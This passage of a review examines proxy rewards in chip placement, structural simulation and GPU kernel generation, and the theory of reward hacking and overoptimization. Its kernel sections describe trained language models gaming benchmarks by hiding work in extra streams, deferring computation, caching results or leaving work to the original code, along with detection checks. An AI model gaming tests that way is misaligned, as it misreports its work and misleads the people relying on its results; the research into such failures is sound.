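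BlackParrot in NanGate45 is an extreme case. In ASAP7, an open academic 7-nanometre technology, annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost (0.808 against 0.908) and total negative slack (−424.8 ns against −1,448.6 ns). Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of nine combinations of circuit and technology. AlphaChip had the better total negative slack in five, according to the figures in the main table, although the count given in the text is six.

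Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the proxy ranks layouts from the same method. They took 30 layouts of the Ariane processor, which has 133 macros, made by AlphaChip trained from scratch. All 30 had a proxy cost below 1.0. They used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 when agreements and disagreements balance.

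| Measure of the finished chip | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

With 30 layouts, two unrelated scores would often have a correlation of up to about 0.25 in either direction by chance. The proxy therefore probably helps predict wirelength and power, but its correlations with timing and area are too small to distinguish from zero.

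### How a narrow sample lowers a correlation

The limit of 1.0 on proxy cost makes a low correlation more likely. Suppose a layout's final score is its proxy cost plus the effect of everything the proxy leaves out, and this effect has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the proxy costs have a standard deviation of 0.2, their ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the final score is

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.89.

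If an analyst keeps only low-cost layouts, whose proxy costs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the correlation falls to

0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.1²) = 0.20.

The proxy is equally accurate in both cases. It can therefore reliably separate good layouts from terrible ones even if its correlation among good layouts is low. But a well-trained agent produces mostly layouts that score well on the proxy, so its later choices depend on how accurate the proxy is within that narrow range.

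The figure of 0.09 from the 30 layouts may understate how informative the proxy is, although the evidence for this comes from two small samples. Cheng and colleagues also list nine training runs of AlphaChip on the same Ariane circuit, with proxy costs from 0.934 to 0.965 and total negative slack from −59.9 to −355.0 ns. The two measures put 31 of the 36 pairs of runs in the same order, a rank correlation of 0.72. For ten annealing runs on the circuit, the correlation is 0.29.

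### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean respond in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) to an earlier version of the study, which tested the proxy on Ariane in 45-nanometre technology. The proxy's rank correlations were 0.257 for routed wirelength, 0.200 for worst negative slack, 0.048 for both power and total negative slack, and −0.010 for area. They point out that all of these are positive except the one for area, which their method treats as a constraint and does not try to reduce. They add that proxies in machine learning often correlate only weakly with the real goal, and cite language models, which learn by predicting the next word.

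They also object to the earlier study's sample. The study used only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of its results, and gave no reason for this limit. It tested a single circuit in an old technology, for which the density and congestion terms probably needed different weights. In newer technologies, congestion causes problems at lower densities.

More broadly, they complain that the study didn't run Google's method properly. It skipped pre-training on other chip blocks, which they consider the method's main advantage. It also collected experience with 26 programs instead of 512, used half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too early.

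Google's own evidence comes from its AI chips, called TPUs. In May 2020, its engineers compared layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. The agent beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The agent produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Google later used 10 of the agent's layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in its Axion processors.

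This is strong evidence that the method can produce good chips, because the judges looked at final metrics and Google had a lot to lose from a bad TPU. The evidence is harder for outsiders to check, because the comparison was internal and Goldie and colleagues say that licence agreements prevent them from publishing comparisons with the commercial placers. The method could also have produced these results without an accurate proxy. If the proxy leads the agent to generally good layouts and engineers check the final metrics before using one, a weak correlation between the proxy and those metrics among the best layouts may do little damage.

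In their revision, Cheng and colleagues address most of the criticisms. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, 256 programs to collect experience, twice the recommended number of training iterations, and circuits in 7-nanometre technology. They also lowered the weight on density from 1.0 to 0.5, as Google engineers advised. On Google's public version of Ariane, their AlphaChip run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787, which suggests they had set it up correctly. Annealing reached 0.750 with 14% less estimated wirelength and far less computing. The public files for this circuit lack timing data, so this comparison can't show which finished chip would be faster.

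According to Cheng and colleagues, no outside group had published a successful reproduction of Google's original results by November 2025. The two sides still disagree about whether AlphaChip outperforms older methods, but they agree that its proxy cost correlates weakly with the final metrics.

### Short wires and slow signals

Proxies other than Google's have the same problem. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduce ChiPBench, a collection of 20 circuits that open-source tools can process from source code to routed chip, and test six placement algorithms. Only eight of the circuits contain macros, so the macro placement results cover at most eight circuits. The table gives each result relative to the default placer in OpenROAD, an open-source design tool. Lower values are better throughout.

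| Algorithm | HPWL of the macros | Routed wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.097 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.059 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

Five of the six algorithms reduced macro wirelength, but only AutoDMP reduced the routed wirelength of the whole chip, and it had the worst timing. MaskPlace had the best timing but the longest wires, so its good timing can't be credited to its reward, which was meant to minimise wirelength.

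Wang and colleagues found weak correlations at two steps between the reward and the finished chip. The HPWL of the macros alone correlates only weakly with the final wirelength because it ignores the standard cells. The HPWL of the complete layout, standard cells included, predicts the final wirelength very well. But the final wirelength correlates only weakly with total and worst negative slack, so even a perfect prediction of wirelength would be a poor guide to timing.

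On a version of Ariane, AutoDMP used 17% less wire than OpenROAD's default placer, but its total negative slack was −1,914 ns, compared with −597 ns for the default. MaskPlace used 15% more wire than the default and had a total negative slack of only −245 ns. Wang and colleagues explain that AutoDMP's layout received fewer buffers, the small cells that a tool inserts to repair slow connections, and that reducing total wirelength can neglect the connections that determine timing.

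Suppose a chip has one critical wire that limits its speed and twenty others with time to spare. In one layout, the critical wire is 2 mm long and the others are 1 mm each, for a total of 22 mm. In another, the critical wire is 4 mm long and the others are 0.8 mm each, for a total of 20 mm. The second layout gets the higher wirelength reward, but its critical signal has to travel twice as far.

### Adding engineers' preferences to the reward

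Xue, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer*, point to another weakness of wirelength rewards. An agent that only minimises wirelength may put macros in the middle of the chip, whereas experienced engineers usually put them near the edges. Macros in the middle divide the space for standard cells into separate regions, which makes wires between cells in different regions longer and harder to route.

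Their agent, MaskRegulate, starts from a complete layout and adjusts one macro at a time. It receives

r = α × (wirelength reward) + (1 − α) × (regularity reward),

with α set to 0.7. The regularity score of a position is its distance from the nearer of the left and right edges plus its distance from the nearer of the top and bottom edges, and lower is better. On a chip measuring 100 by 100, a macro at (10, 20) scores 30 and one in the exact centre scores 100.

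On eight circuits, MaskRegulate's layouts used 17% less routed wire than MaskPlace's on average. Total negative slack improved by 38%, and the number of timing violations fell by 46%. Timing did not improve on every circuit, and on one the total negative slack was 30% worse. Unlike MaskPlace, MaskRegulate also starts from a complete layout, a change that reduced wirelength even without the regularity term. It is therefore unclear how much of the timing improvement comes from the new reward.

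Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, try to learn the reward from engineers' finished layouts. They rebuild each layout one macro at a time, in an assumed order. At every step they compare the engineers' position for the next macro with other legal positions chosen at random, and count how often a reward ranks the engineers' choice first.

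They trained two kinds of reward model. The preference model learns to score the expert's position above a random alternative. The demonstration model learns to score the expert's whole sequence of moves above other sequences. They trained each one separately on 50 layouts of ariane133 and 50 of superblue1, then tested it on a second circuit from each family.

| Circuit | Random scores | Wirelength reward | Demonstration model | Preference model |
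|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training) | 2% | 54% | 77% | 99% |
| superblue1 (training) | 4% | 12% | 78% | 100% |
| ariane136 (new) | 7% | 45% | 64% | 99% |
| superblue18 (new) | 9% | 14% | 38% | 9% |

The wirelength reward agrees with the expert about half the time on the two Ariane circuits, but on the superblue circuits it does little better than random scores. The preference model is almost perfect on three circuits and no better than random on superblue18, which differs a lot from the circuit it was trained on.

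The wirelength reward can favour a layout with worse timing. On ariane133, MaskPlace used 7.21 m of wire, less than the expert's 7.71 m, but its total negative slack was −3,760 ns, compared with −2,767 ns for the expert. An agent with MaskPlace's network but the demonstration model as its reward used 8.91 m of wire and reached −3,067 ns. On six of seven new superblue circuits, the demonstration model led to better total negative slack than MaskPlace's reward.

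However, agreement with an expert is an imperfect test of a reward. On superblue18, the agent trained with the preference model produced a layout with shorter wires and better timing, but more congestion, than the agent trained with the demonstration model. One possible reason is that the test counts every position except the expert's as wrong, although several may be equally good.

*DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wirelength reward but no longer relies on the single layout it ranks first. The agent first trains on wirelength alone to learn what a good value is. It then gets a bonus at the end of an episode if its layout differs from earlier good ones, with large macros counting for more. The layout earns the bonus only if its wirelength is within a small tolerance of the best so far. If the best is 100 and the tolerance is 2%, a layout with a wirelength of 103 gets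 no bonus, however unusual it is. A cap also keeps the bonus small relative to the final placement reward.

The result is a set of different layouts with short wires, from which an engineer can choose after slower tests. On eight circuits, these sets were more varied than those from earlier methods, and their best wirelengths were lower or practically the same. In a separate test on one circuit, the layout with the shortest wirelength did not always have the least estimated congestion, so having several candidates can help. Congestion is still only a proxy, and these circuits don't come with the data needed to calculate timing and power. The experiments therefore can't show whether the extra choice leads to better chips.

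## Exploiting the simulator, the surrogate model or the timer

Wirelength is a poor guide to a chip's timing, but a program can measure it correctly. In other projects, the agent finds designs that the program measures wrongly. The reward formula may be sensible, and the score may be accurate for nearly every design an engineer would draw, but the score for the agent's final design is wrong.

Every simulator, surrogate model and timer makes errors. An agent exploits an error when its search favours a design because of that error. If an agent is minimising stress and the simulation underestimates stress by 5% for every bracket, the ranking of the brackets stays the same and the agent gains nothing. If the simulation underestimates stress by 50% only for brackets with very sharp corners, the agent will learn to make sharp corners. An engineer can check for exploitation by correcting the measurement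 and rescoring the designs. If the agent was exploiting the error, its preferred design will no longer rank first.

### Designs outside the simulator's valid range

Evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best designs in a population and change the copies at random, have been finding faults in simulators since the 1990s. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. One of their four categories is "unintended debugging", in which the algorithm finds and exploits a bug that nobody knew about.

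*Specification Gaming Examples*, a list from the AI company DeepMind, includes two engineering cases. In a 1998 experiment by Feldt, an algorithm for landing aircraft got a perfect score by producing forces so large that the simulator estimated them as zero. This is an overflow error, in which a number is too large for the space the computer stores it in. If the space holds values up to 65,535, for example, 65,536 becomes 0. In the other case, a genetic algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms in the same place, which the physics model did not handle properly. An engineer would not have proposed either design, so ordinary use of the simulators would probably not have revealed the faults.

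Testing on real hardware doesn't always prevent these exploits. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, also on the list, a genetic algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The measurement was correct, but the circuit would presumably fail in a room without computers.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such cases occur. In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue that the underlying problem with simulator bugs is a failure of abstraction. On this view, fixing one bug is not enough, because every simulator simplifies the world.

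The magnesium stent shows how this can happen in commercial software without any bug. The material data behind its simulation end at a plastic strain of 0.177, and beyond that point the simulator keeps the stress constant, so metal strained to 0.2 has the same stress as metal strained to 0.47. When Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca on the original stent, the most strained element reached 0.47. Tosca was minimising stress, so further strain beyond 0.177 carried no penalty. But the 0.47 strain was in the patches that Tosca's target did not cover, so it is unclear how much the missing data contributed.

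A clearer case comes from Tosca's example problem, a plate with a hole. The simulation divides a quarter of the hole's edge into 16 elements. Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on this mesh, but 109.4 on a finer one. Starostina and colleagues attribute the difference to a sharp step in the edge that was too small for the 16 elements to resolve. Most of the improvement was real, since the peak stress was still 36% below that of the original round hole. When language models worked with the same coarse simulation, it made their designs look 4% to 10% better than they were. The models could shape the hole only with smooth bumps, which limited this kind of error, and they had been told that a finer mesh would determine the final score.

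Knowledge of the part can also keep an agent from responding to a simulation artefact. In the stent simulation, three fixed points stop the stent from sliding but put an artificial load on the six crowns next to them. Given the original stent's results, GPT-6 Astra proposed uniform struts, which lowered the strain score by 7.5%. Starostina and colleagues then gave the model the same numbers without saying what they described. This time it moved a link away from one of the artificially loaded crowns, which brought no gain and increased the stent's shortening by 66%. They made only one call with the anonymous numbers, so this could have been chance.

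### Designs that a surrogate model overrates

A surrogate model learns from previously simulated designs. It can be accurate for those but badly wrong for designs that a search reaches later.

Suppose the stress in the bracket's back plate is 1,600/t² megapascals, where t is the thickness in millimetres, and the limit is 200. The thinnest safe plate is then 2.83 mm. The engineer simulates plates of 4 mm and 5 mm, finds stresses of 100 and 64, and uses a straight line through these two points as the surrogate. An agent that minimises weight using this surrogate thins the plate to 1.22 mm, where the predicted stress is 200. The real stress there is about 1,070, more than five times the limit.

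If the surrogate had overestimated the stress in thin plates, the agent would have stopped too early and produced a bracket that was heavy but safe. The search therefore returns designs that the surrogate overrates, and it leaves the ones that the surrogate underrates unexplored. (Choosing the highest of many noisy scores adds a bias in the same direction.)

The engineer can simulate the agent's design and add it to the data. With a third point at 1.22 mm and straight lines between neighbouring points, the surrogate overestimates the stress of plates between 1.22 and 4 mm. The agent stops at 3.71 mm, and each further simulation brings it closer to 2.83 mm from the safe side. This works well with one dimension, but with fifty the surrogate can be wrong in many more directions, and the next search may find another error. Engineers can also make a surrogate pessimistic where it has little data.

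The DeepMind list has two examples from robotics and control. According to its entry on 2017 work by Mishra and colleagues, agents that plan with a learned model of their environment tend to choose plans that pass through the parts the model represents worst. In a 2019 case from Singh, a robot had to push an object onto a marker, and its reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of success and failure. The robot found an odd arm position that the classifier rated as certain success, though the object was not on the marker. The training pictures included no failures of that kind.

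A language model that predicts the result of each design before submitting it is using its own judgement as a surrogate model. In the main stent run, GPT-6 Astra's predictions of the strain score were wrong by 0.010 to 0.020 in the first round (the original stent scored 0.160) and by at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. But 12 of the 14 predictions were too optimistic, possibly because the model submits the designs it expects to do best, which will include some it overrates.

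### Programs that stop the clock early

The best counts of exploitation come from GPU programming. A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor, and small changes to it can make an AI system much faster. KernelBench, a standard test, has 250 tasks. In each, the agent is given working code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must write a faster program with the same output. The score is the original running time divided by the new one.

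*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with this speedup as its reward. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Some of the model's programs moved work into extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. If a program takes 10 milliseconds but its main stream finishes after 0.2, it appears 50 times faster than it is.

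Of the 250 programs, 82 did this, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold. If that figure is an average over all 250 and the other programs were about 3 times faster, the 82 must have appeared almost 50 times faster on average. Instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent the trick, so the team changed the timer to wait for every stream. The final model's programs had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

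A program can earn a very high score without cheating. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The original code carries out the full multiplication, including the zeros, while the trained model's program skips them and is 64 times faster.

Li and colleagues report three other tricks:

- Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the result, after the clock had stopped. Users on GitHub discovered this one.
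- Others reduced the size of the task, for example by processing fewer inputs at once.
- Others saved an earlier result and returned it when new data arrived at the same memory address. The answer was wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass.

To limit measurement errors, the team gave each test its own GPU, ran the old and new programs in random order, and repeated the comparison for 30 minutes. If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous record, they measured it again on another GPU and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. These checks remove random errors, but they can't expose an exploit that also affects the repeat measurement, such as a program that stops the clock early on any GPU.

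They therefore added a second language model that examines the code whenever the reward jumps, using the three most similar known tricks as examples. They also limited each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the average. If the average speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a false 18-fold speedup counts as 1.8. This slows the spread of a trick but still rewards it. They justify the limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speedup is already significant, but this doesn't quite fit the formula, where 1.5 is a number of standard deviations and not a speedup.

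### Programs that leave the work to the original code

Another way to pass is to keep the original code and only appear to replace it. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, saw six versions of this:

- The program calls the original operation and contains no new kernel.
- It calls the original operation, then uses a new kernel to copy the result.
- The new kernel does arithmetic that changes nothing, such as adding zero.
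- The new kernel runs, but the program ignores its output.
- The program contains a new kernel behind a condition that is never met, so the original code always runs.
- The program defines a new kernel and never calls it.

The timer and the correctness check can both be accurate here. The missing measurement is whether the new kernel did the work. The reward formula shows why this matters. A program that fails earns 0, and a correct one earns

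1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)),

where s is its speed relative to code from a standard compiler. Without further checks, a program that leaves everything to existing code and matches the compiler's speed would earn 0.55. A new kernel that is twice as fast earns 0.77. The honest attempt therefore has the higher expected reward only if it works more than about 72% of the time. Before training, GPT-5's programs were correct on 43.7% of the test problems.

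Tehrani and colleagues use two checks. The first traces the code from its starting point and gives zero reward if it finds no path to a new kernel. This catches kernels that are missing or never called, but it can't catch one that runs and does nothing useful. It can also miss a kernel behind a condition that is never met, since the code still refers to it. The second check covers these cases by using GPT-5 as a judge, given descriptions of the known tricks and an extra category for new ones. The judge and the model in training started out as the same model, so they may share blind spots. After training, 77.0% of the programs were correct, but on average they still ran at only 0.81 times the speed of the compiler's code.

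Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kevin* why a weak model is especially likely to learn such tricks. In their first experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the original code instead of writing a kernel. They argue that when a model can't write a correct kernel, the copies are the only attempts with a positive reward, so GRPO reinforces them strongly.

The score for a correct program is 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy, with a speedup of about 1, earns about 1.3. If 15 of 16 attempts fail and the other is a copy, the GRPO formula gives the copy an advantage of 3.9. If instead seven attempts fail, eight are honest kernels that earn 1.8 each, and one is a copy, the copy's advantage is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 for each honest kernel. Better honest attempts therefore greatly reduce the copy's advantage, although they don't make it negative in this example.

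Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, but the reward hacking continued. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, the model combined the easy ones and left the computationally heavy one, such as a convolution, in the original code. The researchers therefore gave zero reward to any program that still used PyTorch's ready-made operations. Because they changed both the model and the checks, the final result doesn't show how much a stronger model helps by itself. GPT-5's tricks also show that a capable model may still cheat.

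They had also tried rewarding programs for compiling or running. This step reward for partial progress caused problems too, because the model then wrote programs that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

### Correct but trivial improvements

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish hacking from what they call lazy optimisation. A hacked program exploits a gap in the measurement or skips the real work, while a lazy one is correct and actually uses a new kernel, but only for a part that hardly affects the running time. By this definition, the stronger model in *Kevin* was lazy, although Baronio and colleagues describe its behaviour as reward hacking.

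In one lazy program, the new kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so no improvement to that kernel could have made the whole program noticeably faster. In a better program, the new kernels accounted for 86.15%.

The two problems need different remedies. To prevent hacking, Liu and colleagues record which kernels run and treat a program as incorrect if it runs none of the new ones. During training with this check, the share of hacked programs on one group of tasks fell from about 20% to 3%. Training without it stopped improving after about 50 steps. AutoTriton, an earlier model, was trained with a simpler rule that only checked for the marker that labels a new kernel. About 10% of its programs on another group of tasks were hacks, compared with 1.7% for Liu and colleagues' model.

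This check doesn't affect lazy programs, because their measurements are accurate. The fault is in the original reward, which gives 1 point for a correct program plus its speedup factor, so a lazy program with no speedup scores 2.0 and a program that is 1.2 times faster scores 2.2. Liu and colleagues add the share of running time spent in new kernels. The lazy program still scores 2.0, but the faster one scores about 3.1 if its share is 86%. They also discard most training examples with a low share. Together with a correction that stabilises training, these changes raised the proportion of programs that were at least 1.2 times faster.

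The new term, the share of runtime spent in new kernels, could create its own problem. Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds. One new program speeds up a small part and takes 9.5 milliseconds, with 0.5 of that in the new kernel, so its reward is 1 + 1.05 + 0.05 = 2.1. Another replaces everything with slower code and takes 12 milliseconds, but its reward is 1 + 0.83 + 1 = 2.83. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup will outweigh the new term because the share can't exceed 1. That doesn't hold for speedups as small as the first program's, although their results suggest that the model mostly didn't exploit this flaw.

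### Fifteen simulations, and who sets them up

Starostina and colleagues' stent study shows how much a language model can achieve when people control the measurement. GPT-6 Astra cut the strain score by 32%, and rebuilding and remeshing the best design changed the score by only 0.0003. The team also set rules in advance to close loopholes. A design that crashed the simulation still used up one of the fifteen runs and could not win, and a difference in score had to exceed 0.004 to count.

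The more detailed model of the whole deployment confirmed the benefit of one of the agent's earlier designs, with damage at the worst spot 63% lower than in the original stent. But the design had drawbacks that the score did not include. It spread the strain over more of the stent, which raised the share of metal damaged beyond a critical level from 7.0% to 8.6%, and it took about 16% more force to crimp.

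On the plate, language models beat Tosca in 9 of 12 runs. The third problem, a single crown, had four dimensions and twelve simulations after the first. A design counted only if the crown still opened as far as the original, to within 0.001 mm. The table shows how much each method's best run reduced the strain, with and without tolerances on the limits.

| Method | Reduction with tolerances | Reduction with exact limits |
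|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 22.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 15.4% | 5.1% |

Most of the best designs used the tolerance on the opening, including some from Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't understand the rules. The rules allowed this and 0.001 mm hardly matters in practice, so it isn't hacking. The zero for Mistral means only that none of the designs it tried in that run improved on the original within the exact limits. But the table shows how quickly an optimiser uses up any tolerance in a measurement, and how much a ranking can depend on that tolerance.

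In all these problems, people wrote and checked the simulation set-up. Starostina and colleagues also gave six language models a task that required them to write the set-up themselves. The models had to shape a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when stretched, without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The correct answer is a bar of uniform width. Five of the models produced a valid set-up in ten of their eleven sessions, and found the correct answer in nine of those ten.

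The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one of nine sessions. In five, it never got the first simulation to run, partly because error messages did not reach it correctly. In the other three, it reported success on a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. The faults were a material that could not deform permanently, a pulling force of zero and a bar with no strain.

The zero-strain result was more likely an error than reward hacking, although a bar with no strain gets a perfect score on a task to minimise strain. The set-up was already wrong before the search began, and nothing in the account suggests that the model chose that set-up for the score. A basic check would have caught at least two of the three faults, since stretching a real bar takes force and produces strain.

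## Why harder optimisation widens the gap between proxy and goal

A simulation error does no harm until the search reaches a design that benefits from it, and a longer search reaches more designs. Even random errors make the winning design look better than it is.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an engineer scores ten equally good brackets and picks the one with the highest score. Each score has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winning score is on average about 1.5 points too high, because the engineer has picked the bracket with the most favourable error. With 100 brackets, the winning score is about 2.5 points too high, and with 1,000 about 3.2. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

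The curse alone is no reason to search less. Real designs differ in quality, and a high score usually comes partly from quality and partly from luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for a proxy that equals the true objective plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions and the noise averages zero,

expected true quality = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E),

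where V is the variance of the true quality and E is the variance of the error. If both variances are 1, half of any lead is real. The best of 100 designs then scores about 3.5 points above the average and is really about 1.8 points better. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 points above the average and is really 2.3 points better. The longer search overstates the result by more, but it still finds a better design.

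Scoring the winning design a second time removes the overstatement, provided that the second score's error is independent of the first's. A new physical test can meet this condition, but rerunning a deterministic simulator only returns the same score.

### Errors that a search can find

An agent can't learn to attract random noise, but it can learn to seek systematic errors, such as understated stress at sharp corners.

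Even a random search eventually runs into such scoring errors. Suppose the scores are exact for 199 designs in 200, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining one in 200 is a degenerate shape that scores 10 but has a true quality of −1. The search keeps the highest-scoring design.

| Designs scored | Chance that a degenerate shape wins | Average true quality of the winner | The same with no degenerate shapes |
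|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 39% | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99% | −0.97 | 3.24 |

A longer search finds worse designs here, even though the proxy is exact for 99.5% of designs. A learning agent would probably find them sooner, because it proposes more degenerate shapes once the first has earned a high reward.

### Proxies that no search can exploit

An engineer would like a proxy that stays safe however hard the agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* turns this wish into a definition. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

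J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In that case, an agent that moves from π′ to π does better on the proxy but worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that cleans a house for someone who values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks fewer clean rooms above more. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

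Randomness makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose three brackets, A, B and C, have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy gives 1 to A and 0 to the other two. This proxy is safe for choosing a finished bracket because, although it scores B and C equally, it never ranks a worse bracket above a better one. But an agent in training chooses its actions with certain probabilities. A policy that produces A 30% of the time and C otherwise has an expected proxy score of 0.3 and an expected true value of 0.3. A policy that always produces B has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.6, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

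The paper proves that this problem is general. On the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite set of policies, the result is more encouraging. The paper states that for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but still distinguishes some of them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do. If the true reward prefers one of the two, a proxy that distinguishes them must either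 agree with that ranking or reverse it, which makes it hackable.

An engineer who compares a fixed list of finished designs is in the finite case, so a safe and simpler proxy will normally exist. But the theorem doesn't show that a particular stress simulation is that proxy. To verify that it is, the engineer would need to know the true order of every pair of designs the simulation ranks. The guarantee also doesn't extend to training, where the agent still chooses among its actions at random.

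The negative result also does not mean that an agent will do harm, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if both policies are so poor that no trained agent would use them. The paper calls its own definition "arguably too strict", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects it as too restrictive.

The 2026 paper also covers agents that plan with an approximate model of what each action does. On large sets of policies, the same impossibility result applies to errors in that model. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe approximate model. This matters for a design agent that uses a learned model to predict both the next state of a process and its score.

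### Larger agents and sudden changes in behaviour

Two 2022 studies measured what happens to the true objective as optimisation gets stronger. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. Depending on the setting, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

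On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents grew. On four of those five, it fell suddenly, when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small agents learned to merge with little disruption. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 20 cars drive at 90 km/h, the average speed is 90 km/h. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 100 km/h, the average is 95 km/h, but the waiting car never arrives.

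Pan and colleagues also let the traffic agent set its acceleration more precisely. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. In *Riverraid*, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not lower the true reward there. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell.

Agents could hack the proxy reward even when it correlated highly with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation from 30 episodes per agent and found it was positive in all but one of the settings they tested. It was usually lower for the trained agent than for the same agent early in training, as one would expect if training moves the agent towards behaviour on which the two rewards diverge.

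These networks were small by current standards, and four of the nine proxies caused no drop as the networks grew. Still, the sudden changes suggest that engineers can miss a flaw in a reward if they test it only on small agents. Those agents may not be capable enough to find the flaw, and the trend across a few of them may not predict a sudden change in larger ones.

### The rise and fall of true reward

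To plot the whole curve, Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed to measure the true objective repeatedly. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers from a language model. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

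They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. For best-of-n sampling,

K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

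so K is about 1.4 for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

With d = √K, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best of 10 answers gains 0.90, the best of 1,400 gains the maximum of 1.25, and the best of 60,000 gains 1.16. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on samples of up to 60,000.

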